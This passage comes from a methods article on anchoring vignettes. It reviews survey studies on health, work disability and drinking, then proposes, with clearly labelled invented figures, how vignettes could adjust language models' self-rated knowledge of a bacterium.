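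This saving depends on having data on traits that predict respondents' thresholds. Two respondents with the same recorded traits get the same thresholds, even if they use the scale differently. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises researchers who lack such data to give the vignettes to all respondents and use the rank method.

Traits alone also give a rather crude estimate of an individual's level. Two people with the same traits get the same estimate, even if one answers "no say at all" and the other "unlimited say". King and colleagues therefore combine the trait-based estimate with the person's own answer, giving the answer more weight when traits predict levels poorly.

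### Choosing vignettes

A vignette is useful only if it separates respondents. *Anchoring Vignettes* gives the example of a vignette about someone who can run 500 miles in a day. Researchers would learn nothing about ordinary people's mobility from it, because all respondents would give the runner the same rating and rate themselves lower.

The ideal vignette for comparing two groups with CHOPIT lies between their thresholds. The threshold between "no say" and "little say" is 0.59 in Mexico and −0.47 in China, so Mexicans would usually rate a person at about 0 as having "no say", while the Chinese would usually choose "little say". All five vignettes are above 0.59, so a vignette about someone with even less influence than Moses would have helped to measure this difference more precisely.

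King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, but found that the first two or three brought most of the benefit if they were close to the respondents' own levels. To choose among vignettes, King and Wand use entropy, the measure of disagreement from the bacteria study, to measure how evenly a set spreads respondents over the places. Higher entropy is better here, and with natural logarithms the maximum is $\ln(2J+1)$, when all places have equal shares. The entropy depends on where the researcher puts respondents who have a range of places, so the method cautiously assigns them to the places that make it as small as possible.

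Wand and colleagues compare four vignettes about political freedom. Kay openly criticises the government in newspapers, Michael speaks his mind regardless of who is listening, Bob writes letters under a false name, and Sonny is afraid to speak even at home.

| Vignettes | Possible places | Minimum entropy | Respondents with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 3 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Kay and Michael | 5 | 0.92 | 684 |
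| Bob and Sonny | 5 | 1.49 | 425 |
| Kay, Bob and Sonny | 7 | 1.85 | 532 |
| All four | 9 | 1.90 | 1,013 |

The Kay and Michael vignettes together are less informative than the Bob vignette alone. Respondents saw little difference between Kay and Michael: 44% gave them the same rating, 32% thought Michael was freer and 24% thought Kay was. Adding the Michael vignette to the other three barely increases the entropy and nearly doubles the number of respondents with a range.

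The researchers had originally ranked Kay as freer than Michael. Wand and colleagues reversed this pair and one other, both of which respondents had tended to rank the opposite way. Among the 3,267 respondents who used at least two categories across the six vignettes, the number whose ratings fitted the order rose from 773 to 1,246. Researchers may use either their own order or the respondents' consensus, but they must apply the same one to everybody.

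A vignette can have high entropy without being valid. If people in two countries understood it differently, their answers might spread over more positions, and the vignette would look more informative than it is.

### Mobility in six countries

Salomon and Tandon tested vignettes in China, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in preparation for the World Health Survey. A total of 3,012 adults rated their own health, and 406 of them also rated vignettes about mobility. The researchers wrote 15 of these, ranging from an athlete who runs 20 km twice a week to a person who can only blink. Each of the 406 rated 10 vignettes, and five were used in all six countries.

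The share of people who reported no difficulty moving around ranged from 45% in Sri Lanka to 85% in the United Arab Emirates. Some of this difference may have been real, since the respondents in the Emirates were fairly young, with an average age of 33.

But Sri Lankans tended to rate the mobility of the same fictional people in the vignettes less favourably than Chinese respondents did, so they would probably also have rated their own mobility less favourably even if it had been the same. Age may explain part of this. The Chinese sample was the oldest, with an average age of 49, and when people in Myanmar, Pakistan and Turkey rated one vignette, the oldest were more lenient than the youngest.

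Respondents mostly agreed on how to order the vignettes. About three quarters of the individual orderings matched the overall average ordering exactly, and most of the rest had only one or two inconsistencies. This supports vignette equivalence, though people can agree on an order and still disagree about how far apart the fictional people are. Salomon and Tandon did not calculate adjusted health ratings, so their study shows that thresholds probably differed, but not how much of the gap between countries those differences explain.

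### Work disability in the Netherlands and the United States

Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007), in *Vignettes and Self-Reports of Work Disability*, estimated how much differences in thresholds explain a gap between two countries. In the Netherlands, 36.8% of people aged 45 to 54 said that a health problem limited the work they could do, compared with 17.6% in the United States. Yet most of the illnesses studied were at least as common among Americans.

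Researchers gave 15 vignettes to 1,977 Dutch and 672 American respondents, with five each about pain, emotional problems and heart disease. One fictional person, Katie, has occasional back pain at work but has had none for several months. Among Americans, 38.4% said she was not limited at all, compared with 24.9% of the Dutch. The Dutch were therefore quicker to call a mild problem a limitation, but they were less likely to call the most serious pain case "extremely" limited.

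The researchers also included 15,740 Americans from another survey who had reported on their own health but had never seen the vignettes. They predicted these respondents' thresholds from their traits. Americans had answered yes or no about themselves, but the vignettes used five categories. The Dutch had answered both versions of the question, so Kapteyn and colleagues used their answers to locate the yes-or-no threshold on the five-category scale. They then assumed that this threshold had the same relative position in both countries.

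The next table gives estimated work disability rates for people aged 51 to 64 when the American thresholds are applied to both countries. The first row shows the unadjusted rates.

| Vignettes used | Netherlands | United States | Part of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 22.7% | – |
| All 15 | 28.3% | 22.8% | 58% |
| Emotional problems only | 24.3% | 22.8% | 89% |
| Pain only | 28.2% | 22.8% | 59% |
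| Heart disease only | 32.9% | 22.8% | 23% |

With all 15 vignettes, differences in thresholds explain more than half of the gap. But the three sets of vignettes lead to very different conclusions, even though respondents answered only one question about their own ability to work. Kapteyn and colleagues had expected thresholds to differ more for subjective problems than for heart disease, and the results fit that expectation.

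They also fitted a model with separate thresholds for each type of problem. It gave nearly the same overall rates, 28.5% and 23.1%, so their main finding doesn't depend on assuming common thresholds. But a researcher who had written only heart vignettes would have concluded that the Dutch and Americans used the scale in much the same way.

Kapteyn and colleagues randomly gave each fictional person a male or female name, and respondents of both sexes rated the fictional men as more limited than women with the same symptoms. The effect was statistically significant for pain and heart disease. If a survey had used only male names in one country and only female names in the other, researchers would have mistaken this effect for a difference in national thresholds.

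## Writing and using vignettes for language models

Since nobody appears to have used vignettes to adjust language models' self-reports, the procedure below is a proposal.

The closest evidence comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model scored essays 219 points higher on average than the most severe, although the scores of all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Comparing a model's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that this method can remove.

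A modest number of shared objects can therefore show how differently models use a scale. But Sunkavalli used essays to correct the marking of other essays. A vignette adjustment is a bigger step, because it takes thresholds from a model's ratings of a fictional system and applies them to the model's rating of itself.

### Three vignettes about a bacterium

The researcher first fixes the subject, here *Bacillus cereus*, a soil bacterium that can cause food poisoning. The next step is to list things a system might know about it. The first five items below come from the traits in MicrobeLLM's prompts, and the other three are more specialised. From lowest to highest, the vignettes are:

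> A language model answers questions about *Bacillus cereus* from memory. It can state what shape the cells are and how they react to Gram staining, but not whether the species moves, needs oxygen or forms spores, which illnesses it causes, which tests distinguish it from related species, or which genes produce its toxins.

> A language model answers questions about *Bacillus cereus* from memory. It can describe the shape of the cells, how they react to Gram staining, and whether the species moves, needs oxygen, or forms spores. It cannot name the illnesses the species causes, the tests that distinguish it from related species, or the genes that produce its toxins.

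> A language model answers questions about *Bacillus cereus* from memory. It can give the cells' shape and their reaction to Gram staining, and state whether the species moves, needs oxygen, or forms spores. It can also list the illnesses the species causes and the tests that distinguish it from related species, but it cannot identify the genes that produce the species' toxins.

The self-report asks "How much do you know about *Bacillus cereus*, answering from memory?" The question after each vignette is "How much does this language model know about *Bacillus cereus*?", with the same answer options.

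Each fictional system knows everything the one before it knows, and more, so there is only one correct order. The vignettes about Kay and Michael in the survey on political freedom had no such order, and respondents disagreed about which of the two was freer. Every vignette also mentions all eight items, which keeps the lengths similar. If the more knowledgeable systems had longer descriptions, a model could rate length instead of knowledge.

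The vignettes avoid the words of the rubric. If a vignette says that a system has "extensive" knowledge, a model can just repeat the word, whatever its own threshold for using it. Near-synonyms cause the same problem, and MicrobeLLM's software contains a list of them, including "minimal", "basic", "intermediate", "detailed" and "comprehensive". The vignettes also don't state facts about the species, such as whether it forms spores. If they did, a model that believed otherwise might give the fictional system a lower rating for what it took to be an error.

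The fictional system should resemble the respondent except in what it knows. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends this for people because respondents are then more likely to rate themselves and the fictional person by the same standard. A vignette for a language model should therefore describe another language model that answers from memory, without giving its developer, size or release date. Naming a real model would let its reputation affect the rating.

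Adding to a vignette that the system is "like you" may not help much. Grol-Prokopczyk reports in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* that people often seem to ignore instructions to think of a fictional person as someone their own age. Asking a model to suppose that it knew only certain facts is riskier, since it would have to set aside what it knows. The survey guide advises against such vignettes for people, who find it hard to imagine a changed version of themselves.

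Three to five vignettes are enough for a pilot. If every model calls the lowest one "limited" and the highest one "extensive", those two provide no information, and the researcher should replace them with vignettes about systems closer to the middle. The guide suggests choosing each respondent's next vignette based on their previous answers, which would be easy with models because they can return to the task at any time.

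Vignettes need a separate pilot for each new subject. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* found that its concrete descriptions of scale points gave the expected rating for 88% to 90% of comments about satisfaction and purchase intentions, but only 33% to 56% of those about ease and importance.

### Test scores or lists of abilities

A vignette could instead state a test result:

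> A language model answered 100 short factual questions about *Bacillus cereus* from memory and got 55 right.

This has three advantages: all models get the same number, the researcher can write a vignette for any score, and the thresholds are measured in test points. If model A starts to answer "extensive" more often than not at a score of 80, and model B does so at 60, their thresholds are 20 points apart.

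Such thresholds could help explain the gap in the earlier matching test, where A had to score about 80% to be as likely to answer "extensive" about itself as B was at 60%. If the thresholds measured with the score vignettes are also 20 points apart, they explain the whole gap. If they are only 5 points apart, the other 15 points come from B overestimating its knowledge more than A does. This reasoning depends on response consistency.

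Vignettes that describe a system by its test score are useless with a numerical rubric. If the question defines "moderate" as 38 to 72 correct answers, a system with 55 is "moderate" by definition, and any model that can read the rubric will rate it that way. Agreement between models would not show how they rate themselves when they have no score to look up. If the labels have no numerical definitions, the models have to interpret the 55 themselves, but they may do so by analogy with school marks, which might not be how they rate their own knowledge.

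Lists of abilities describe a fictional system in terms that a model could apply to itself. They also work with a numerical rubric, because the researcher can ask how many of 100 questions the system would answer correctly. However, models may differ in how much knowledge they think the same list represents.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score transcripts of companies' calls with investors on 13 qualities, including sentiment and clarity. The rank correlation between models averaged only 0.52. Models should agree more about short, nested lists than about long transcripts and vague qualities, but researchers need to check this.

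Lists are better for the adjustment itself. Adding score vignettes with bare labels as a second set is useful, because a difference between two models is more credible if both sets show it.

### Collecting the ratings

Each rating should come from a fresh conversation that contains one vignette and nothing else. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) presented questionnaire items to models this way. Each self-report should also have its own conversation. People remember earlier vignettes and try to keep their answers consistent, but a model in a new conversation has no earlier answers to match.

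Random order still matters, because a model that runs on a company's servers can change during a study. Sunkavalli lost access to one model partway through. He also compared five pairs of model versions, and in every pair the two versions differed in severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a researcher collected all the vignette ratings in March and all the self-reports in May, an update in April could look like a difference in knowledge. Mixing the two kinds of request throughout the study spreads the effect of any update over both. Researchers also need to collect new vignette ratings for each new version of a model.

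Vignettes and self-reports must use the same answer options. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked models whether one business model was better than another. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" when the choice was yes or no, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale. Thresholds from one format may therefore be wrong for another.

Self-ratings and vignette ratings should also use the same response labels. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and avoided "rather important" regardless of its meaning. A tendency to avoid the word "moderately" doesn't distort the adjustment if it affects both kinds of rating equally.

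The same work put each survey question in 6 to 20 wordings and combined the results. Researchers could similarly write five wordings of each vignette and of the self-report question, and run each wording 20 times. This takes no more compute than running a single wording 100 times, and the result depends less on any one wording.

Researchers could also show the vignettes first and then ask for the self-report in the same conversation. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found this order useful for people. With models, the vignettes would work like examples added to a rubric, and this order is worth testing as a separate version of the question. But self-reports collected this way shouldn't be combined with vignette ratings from fresh conversations, because the models may have used different thresholds in the two settings.

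### Adjusting by rank

The rank method replaces a self-report with its place among the same model's vignette ratings. If there are many runs, the researcher can use the median rating of each vignette and the median self-report. The table shows invented ratings on a five-point scale, and what those ratings would mean if both models treated 1 and 2 as limited, 3 as moderate, and 4 and 5 as extensive.

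| Scale | Model | Three vignettes, lowest first | Self-report | Place (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | A | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Five points | B | 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Three categories | A | limited, limited, extensive | moderate | 5 |
| Three categories | B | limited, extensive, extensive | extensive | 4 to 6 |

On the five-point scale, B rates itself 4 and A rates itself 3. But A's self-report falls between its ratings of the second and third vignettes, which is place 5, while B's equals its rating of the second vignette, which is place 4. A therefore ranks higher after the adjustment. B rated every vignette higher than A did, so its 4 indicates less knowledge than a 4 from A would.

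With three categories, B gives the same answer for the second vignette, the third vignette and itself. Its self-report could belong in place 4, 5 or 6, so nobody can tell whether it is above or below A's. The result also depends on where the models divide the scale. If both treated 2 as moderate instead of limited, A would be in place 4 and B would still be somewhere from 4 to 6, so B would be level with A or ahead of it.

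A five-point scale prevents tied ratings only if the models use all five points. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), 27% of people's answers to survey questions were at either end of the scale, compared with 2.4% of answers from gpt-5.4-mini, which was standing in for human respondents. A model that behaves this way when rating knowledge is effectively using a three-point scale. Using fewer vignettes, spaced further apart, reduces ties but also leaves fewer positions in which a self-rating can fall relative to the vignettes.

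### Adjusting by frequency

Medians also discard much of the information from repeated runs. Suppose the researcher gives each model one vignette and the self-report question many times, and counts how often the answer is "extensive". These figures are invented too.

| Model | Vignette rated "extensive" | Itself rated "extensive" | Vignette minus threshold | Itself minus threshold | Itself minus vignette |
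|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | −0.84 | −0.52 | 0.32 |
| B | 80% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.25 | −0.59 |

The rank method would find only ties here, because A usually answers lower than "extensive" for both the vignette and itself, and B usually answers "extensive" for both. The frequencies differ, though. A answers "extensive" more often for itself than for the vignette, and B answers it more often for the vignette than for itself.

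The probit version turns each percentage into a distance from the model's threshold with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Subtracting the vignette's distance from the model's own removes the threshold:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_i^{\text{self}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_i^{\text{vignette}}) = (\mu_i + b_i - \tau_i) - (\theta - \tau_i) = \mu_i + b_i - \theta$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the model's actual knowledge, $b_i$ its self-perception bias, $\tau_i$ its threshold for "extensive", and $\theta$ the level of the fictional system, which is the same for both models. A is 0.32 above the fictional system and B is 0.59 below it, so A is about 0.91 error units above B. Before the adjustment, B was 0.78 ahead. The adjustment does not remove the bias $b_i$, so A leads in perceived knowledge but not necessarily in actual knowledge.

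The calculation assumes that the random error has the same spread in all four percentages, which could easily be wrong. Vignette ratings may vary less than self-reports, because a vignette contains everything a model needs to rate it, while a question about the model's own knowledge does not. If the error in vignette ratings had half the spread of the error in self-reports for both models, A's lead would shrink from 0.91 to 0.06. If it had less than about 46% of the spread, B would lead.

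Spreads differ among people. In Wand and colleagues' data on political freedom, the estimated spreads for the six vignettes ranged from 0.73 to 1.32 times that of the self-reports.

We can use the other categories to check the spread. A model's two thresholds should be equally far apart whether it rates itself or a vignette. Suppose A answers "limited" about itself in 20% of runs and "extensive" in 30%, which puts its thresholds 1.37 self-report units apart. If it calls the vignette "limited" in 5% of runs and "extensive" in 20%, they are 2.49 vignette units apart. Since the real distance is the same, a vignette unit is 0.55 of a self-report unit, and the simple subtraction is wrong. A full ordered probit can be used to estimate the spreads and thresholds together from all the categories.

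The error may also differ between A and B, for example because one developer's default settings produce more varied text. A second vignette, about a more knowledgeable system, helps with this. Suppose A calls this system's knowledge "extensive" 60% of the time and B does so 95% of the time. The two fictional systems would be 1.09 units apart by A's ratings and 0.80 by B's, so one of A's units equals 0.73 of B's. A's lead is then 0.82 of B's units instead of 0.91.

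Some models' answers may vary too little for this method. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), one model played a series of different people and gave the same answer to a question about disliking change in 552 of 560 runs. If a model calls a vignette "extensive" in every run, the formula gives an infinite distance, which shows only that the vignette is well above the threshold. More runs of the same prompt are unlikely to solve this, but vignettes closer to the threshold will. Varying the wording may also work, provided that the researcher varies the self-report question in the same way.

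### Hundreds of vignettes from one model

A person can rate perhaps a dozen vignettes before losing patience, but a language model can rate hundreds. Researchers can therefore estimate each model's thresholds from its own answers instead of predicting them from its traits, so they don't have to assume, for example, that all small models have the same thresholds.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) takes advantage of this in a study of social attitudes. It builds vignettes from every combination of a set of attributes and has models rate all of them, where a survey of people might cover only a sample. The eight items about *Bacillus cereus*, each either known or unknown to the fictional system, give 256 combinations. Ten ratings of each would take 2,560 short requests per model. The researcher can then fit

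$$P(\text{extensive}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_t w_t x_t - \tau_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the system can answer item $t$ and 0 if it can't, $w_t$ is how much that item adds to the system's level, and $\sigma_i$ is the spread of model $i$'s error. The weights are the same for all models, which is how the equation expresses vignette equivalence. If the fit improves greatly when each model has its own weights, the models disagree about what counts as knowing a lot about a bacterium. Some combinations are odd, such as a system that can name the toxin genes but not the shape of the cells, and the researcher may prefer to leave those out.

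Having so many levels also lets us check whether a language model uses every category. *Rating the Raters* found that for questions about violence, dehumanisation and genocide, the thresholds between answers were out of order, even though the nine language models often agreed closely. In the kind of statistical model the paper uses, this means that some answers are never the most likely at any level. If "moderate" is not a language model's most common answer for any of the 256 vignettes, that language model is treating the question as a choice between two categories.

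All these ratings still come from one respondent. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) had five models label the same lyrics in two rounds and found that the labels varied more between models than between rounds. Sunkavalli likewise found that repeated scoring made a model's marks more stable but not more accurate.

In the example with A and B, 100 runs of each question would give a 95% confidence interval for A's lead of about 0.37 to 1.44, and 1,000 runs would narrow it to 0.74 to 1.07. Both intervals cover only the randomness in the models' answers to this vignette. A may have interpreted the vignette as describing less knowledge than B did, for reasons unrelated to its threshold, and another thousand runs would not remove that difference.

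Let $\omega$ be the typical size of such a quirk, $J$ the number of vignettes and $R$ the number of runs of each. The sampling variance of a model's estimated threshold is then roughly

$$\frac{\omega^2}{J} + \frac{2}{JR}$$

The 2 is about the variance that a single run contributes when a model chooses a category 20% or 80% of the time. If $\omega$ is 0.4, one vignette with 1,000 runs gives a standard error of 0.40, while ten vignettes with 20 runs each give 0.16 with a fifth as many runs in total. Researchers should therefore add vignettes before adding runs. To calculate a confidence interval, they should resample whole vignettes, keeping all runs of each together.

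### Answers of "unrecognised"

The NA option, labelled "unrecognised" in the question proposed earlier, needs different treatment in self-reports and in vignette ratings. In a self-report it is informative, but it can easily be lost in the standard software. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, users of the rank method in Wand and colleagues' package must drop any respondent with a missing answer. The probit version drops only the missing answer.

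Suppose a model answers "unrecognised" for 40 of 100 subjects, "limited" or "moderate" for 30, and "extensive" for 30. If the researcher codes "unrecognised" as missing, the share of "extensive" answers rises from 30% to 50%, and the model's estimated level rises by 0.52 error units. Both increases occur only because this coding excludes the 40 subjects the model knows least about.

One solution is to make "unrecognised" the lowest category, with its own threshold, and to write a vignette near that threshold, such as one describing a system that can say only that *Bacillus cereus* is a bacterium. The other is to analyse recognition separately, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does by recording NA as a yes-or-no outcome for each run. The researcher would report how many subjects each model recognises, then adjust the self-reports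 only for subjects that all the models recognise. This is safer when the NA option has more than one meaning, as in the templates from the bacteria study, because an NA answer then doesn't clearly belong at the bottom of the scale.

A model that answers "unrecognised" to one of the three vignettes above has probably answered about itself, because the fictional system plainly recognises the species. Counting this answer as a very low rating would distort the model's thresholds. The researcher should leave it out and report how often such answers occur, because a model that gives them regularly isn't rating the vignettes. Refusals and unreadable replies are ordinary missing answers, and the researcher can ask again.

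## Checking whether the adjustment can be trusted

Vignette adjustment assumes that a model judges itself by the same standard it applies to the vignettes (response consistency) and that different models read each vignette the same way (vignette equivalence). A researcher can calculate the adjustment even if either assumption is false, but the adjusted answers may then be further from the truth than the original ones. Survey researchers have tested both assumptions on people, with mixed results. The tests for language models below are only proposals.

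### Response consistency in people

Researchers can estimate people's thresholds from vignette ratings or from a comparison of self-reports with an objective measure. Response consistency implies that both methods give the same thresholds.

Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2007), in *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales*, tried this with students in Dublin. The students said how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day and rated their own drinking in five categories from "mild" to "extreme". They also rated fictional students who had a given number of drinks on a night out. The table shows how many chose "excessive" or "extreme", the top two categories.

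| Number of drinks | All students, rating the fictional student | Students who drink about this much, rating the fictional student | The same students, rating themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| 7–10 | 38.7% | 19.2% | 19.6% |
| 10 or more | 70.3% | 39.9% | 47.8% |

Heavy drinkers were much more lenient towards the fictional students than other respondents were, and almost as lenient towards themselves. The two sets of ratings match very closely in the middle row and less closely in the other two. Among students who had 5 or 6 drinks, 18.7% called their own drinking mild, but only 7.8% said this of the fictional student. Self-ratings may be more spread out because students know how often they themselves drink, while the vignettes don't mention how often the fictional student does.

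The adjustment raised the correlation between self-rated drinking and the reported number of drinks from about 0.64 to 0.74. It also brought the gap between foreign and Irish students' self-ratings closer to the gap in their number of drinks. Foreign students' self-ratings were 0.22 units below Irish students' before the adjustment and 0.57 below after it, compared with 0.84 below by number of drinks.

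The formal test, however, rejected response consistency when self-ratings and the number of drinks were assumed to measure exactly the same thing. Van Soest and colleagues doubt that assumption, because the number of drinks per occasion leaves out how often a student drinks. A standard criterion for choosing between statistical models also favoured dropping it and keeping response consistency. But they acknowledge that their data can't really show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

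In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) used more objective measures from a survey of older people in England: nine cognitive tests for 1,782 people, and walking speed and specific physical difficulties for 1,280. Their strict test compares the two sets of thresholds, while a weaker test compares only the distances between neighbouring thresholds. If the objective measures miss some aspect of health, this may shift all of a group's estimated thresholds by the same amount without changing the distances between them.

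| | Memory and concentration | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, strict test | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 |
| Response consistency, weaker test | p = 0.287 | p = 0.026 |
| Vignette equivalence | p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 |
| Correlation with objective measures before adjustment | 0.508 | 0.421 |
| Correlation with objective measures after adjustment | 0.459 | 0.401 |

A small p-value is evidence against the assumption. Every test except the weaker one for memory and concentration gave a small p-value, and the adjustment made self-reports agree slightly less with the objective measures.

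One of these failures could have a parallel in language models. People under 65 who weren't working reported more trouble with memory and concentration than others with the same test scores, but they did not judge the fictional people in the vignettes more strictly. They may have wanted to justify not working, which is a reason to describe their own health as poor but not anyone else's. Vignettes can't correct for this kind of motive. The researchers did not find the same pattern for mobility.

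Bago d'Uva and colleagues consider several defences of the method. The tests are demanding, and a researcher may be satisfied if the adjustment moves answers in the right direction. It usually did, but the lower correlations suggest that this wasn't enough. The objective measures may also be incomplete. For example, people who aren't working may accurately report cognitive problems that the nine tests missed.

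Incomplete measures can explain why vignettes sometimes corrected too little, but not why the two methods sometimes corrected in opposite directions. The clearest case was ethnicity, though only about 20 people in one sample and 15 in the other were not white. The researchers suggest that vignettes may work better for narrow topics, such as drinking. Knowledge of a single subject is fairly narrow too, and factual questions measure it more directly than walking speed measures mobility.

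A more direct test has people rate themselves without knowing it. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2011), in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, asked members of an internet panel to describe and rate their own health. In a later interview, the respondents rated vignettes that in fact described their own health. Response consistency held for sleep. For mobility, concentration, breathing and mood, the results contradicted either response consistency or the experiment's additional assumptions, and further analysis suggested that the additional assumptions were the more likely problem.

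Interviews give some idea of why consistency fails. Au and Lorgelly (2014), in *Anchoring vignettes for health comparisons*, found that people were more likely to rate themselves and a fictional person by the same standard if they imagined themselves in that person's state. Vignettes about overall health also worked better than vignettes about a single aspect of it. The vignettes about *Bacillus cereus* in the previous section therefore cover a system's knowledge of the whole species.

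A rise in reliability, meaning how well a person's answers to related questions agree, is weaker evidence that an adjustment can be trusted. Weiss and Roberts (2018), in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, found that adjusting with vignettes made personality scores in Rwanda and the Philippines more reliable. But the adjusted scores were less closely related to counterproductive behaviour at work, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Answers adjusted with the same vignette ratings share any errors in those ratings, and this alone can make them agree more.

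### Response consistency in language models

Training might affect what a model says about itself more than what it says about others. Suppose one developer trains a model to be modest about its abilities and another trains a model to sound capable and helpful. The modest model may rate itself lower while rating fictional systems the same as the other model does. The vignettes would then show no difference in thresholds, and the adjustment would not remove the effect of the training.

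Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) show in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* how easily first-person answers can change. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complete a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the second instruction significantly shifted all five personality traits in the socially desirable direction in every model (45 of 45 shifts). When the models instead compared pairs of equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

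These results support only the first half of the concern, that a model's answers about itself can change. That support is indirect, because the models spoke as assigned characters. The models didn't rate anyone else. The same instruction might have changed their ratings of other people just as much, in which case response consistency would have held. The study also changed the models' instructions rather than their training.

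Pairing doesn't solve the problem for self-reports of knowledge. A model's report of which of two subjects it knows better doesn't show whether it knows either of them better than another model does.

A test of response consistency needs ratings of both the model itself and a fictional system. The researcher collects them under a neutral instruction, an instruction to be modest and an instruction to make a good impression, with every rating in a fresh conversation. Suppose that a model answers "extensive" at these invented rates:

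| What the model rates | Neutral instruction | Instruction to impress | Shift in error units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 30% | 60% | 0.78 |
| The fictional system | 20% | 25% | 0.17 |

If the instruction changed only a single set of thresholds, the self-rating and the vignette rating would shift by about the same amount. Here the self-rating rises by 0.78 units and the vignette rating by only 0.17, so a vignette adjustment would leave 0.61 units of the self-rating's rise uncorrected.

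A failure of this kind doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison. If models A and B both have a bias of 0.61 units in their own favour, the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one adjusted level from the other. The researcher therefore needs to run the test on both models and compare the results.

Instructions are only a rough substitute for training, but researchers can test training directly on models whose weights are available. They could fine-tune two copies of one model, one on modest answers about its abilities and the other on confident answers. The examples should concern something unrelated, such as writing code, so that neither copy learns about bacteria. If the copies then rate themselves differently on *Bacillus cereus* but rate the vignettes alike, training can break response consistency. Researchers should also give both copies the factual test, in case fine-tuning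 changed what they can recall.

This experiment would show that such an effect is possible, but it wouldn't establish that the effect explains a difference between two commercial models, because their developers changed many things at once and outsiders usually can't see the training data.

### Vignette equivalence in people

Researchers usually check vignette equivalence by seeing whether respondents put the vignettes in the same order. In the English survey, counting ties as consistent, 93.4% of respondents ordered the cognition vignettes consistently and 94.5% did so for mobility. Yet the formal test rejected vignette equivalence for both.

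The formal test looks at the distances that people perceive between vignettes, not just the order. It adds a term to the model of how respondent $i$ perceives vignette $j$:

$$Z^*_{ij} = \theta_j + \lambda_j X_i + u_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 0$$

Here $X_i$ stands for traits such as age or education, and $\lambda_j$ is how much these traits change the perceived distance between vignette $j$ and the first vignette. If all respondents perceive the same distances, every $\lambda_j$ is zero. The test can't detect a group that perceives every fictional person as healthier by the same amount, because such a shift looks exactly like a difference in thresholds.

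Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, ran the test at sites in eight African and Asian countries. Average ratings almost always followed the intended order, but the spacing between them varied. The average rating of the middle mobility vignette lay 67% of the way from that of the mildest vignette to that of the most severe at the site in Ghana, and 43% of the way in Indonesia.

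The formal test rejected vignette equivalence between countries, even though it allows for unevenly spaced thresholds, which could also produce this pattern. Response consistency failed too, though only three sites had the objective measures to test it, with 293 people for mobility and 373 for cognition. The researchers concluded that they could not use the vignettes to adjust self-ratings across countries. Vignette equivalence did hold within some countries, including India.

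Such failures can arise when readers bring different background knowledge to a description. In Grol-Prokopczyk's hypothetical example, readers in a poor country might take a character's obesity as a sign of having enough to eat, while readers in a rich country associate it with diabetes.

She also points out that researchers often change a character's age or sex to match the respondent. They then have to assume that the altered vignettes still describe the same level of health. In the Dublin survey, respondents judged the same number of drinks more harshly when the character had a female name. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether they applied stricter thresholds to women or thought that the same amount of alcohol affects women more.

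Bago d'Uva and colleagues blame some of the failures on vague wording. Phrases such as "has difficulty" and "some light household work" are open to interpretation, much as the answer categories are. They recommend naming specific activities and exact frequencies.

### Vignette equivalence in language models

The *Bacillus cereus* vignettes avoid some of this vagueness and have only one correct order, so a model that orders them wrongly has misread them or answered at random. Researchers should report how often each model gets the order wrong. A correct order isn't enough to show that the adjustment can be trusted, as the English survey shows.

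They can check the spacing with the frequencies from repeated runs. If $p_{ij}$ is how often model $i$ calls vignette $j$ "extensive", the position of the second vignette between the first and the third is

$$q_i = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_{i2}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{i1})}{\Phi^{-1}(p_{i3}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{i1})}$$

The model's threshold cancels in the subtractions, and the spread of its random error cancels in the division, as long as the spread is the same for all three vignettes. If vignette equivalence holds, $q$ should therefore be the same for every model. The following percentages are invented.

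| Model | First vignette | Second vignette | Third vignette | Position of the second, $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0.42 |
| B | 30% | 40% | 90% | 0.15 |

Both models rank the vignettes correctly. But A rates the second system almost halfway between the other two, while B rates it only slightly better than the first. B may give little weight to knowing whether a bacterium moves, needs oxygen or forms spores. An adjustment based on the second vignette would give a different result from one based on the first or the third.

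Like the test for people, this one can't detect a model that rates every fictional system's knowledge too low by the same amount. A second set of vignettes that give a test score instead of a list of abilities can help. If the ability vignettes put A's and B's thresholds 0.90 units apart and the score vignettes put them 0.30 apart, at least one set doesn't mean the same thing to both models.

Researchers can also change details that shouldn't matter:

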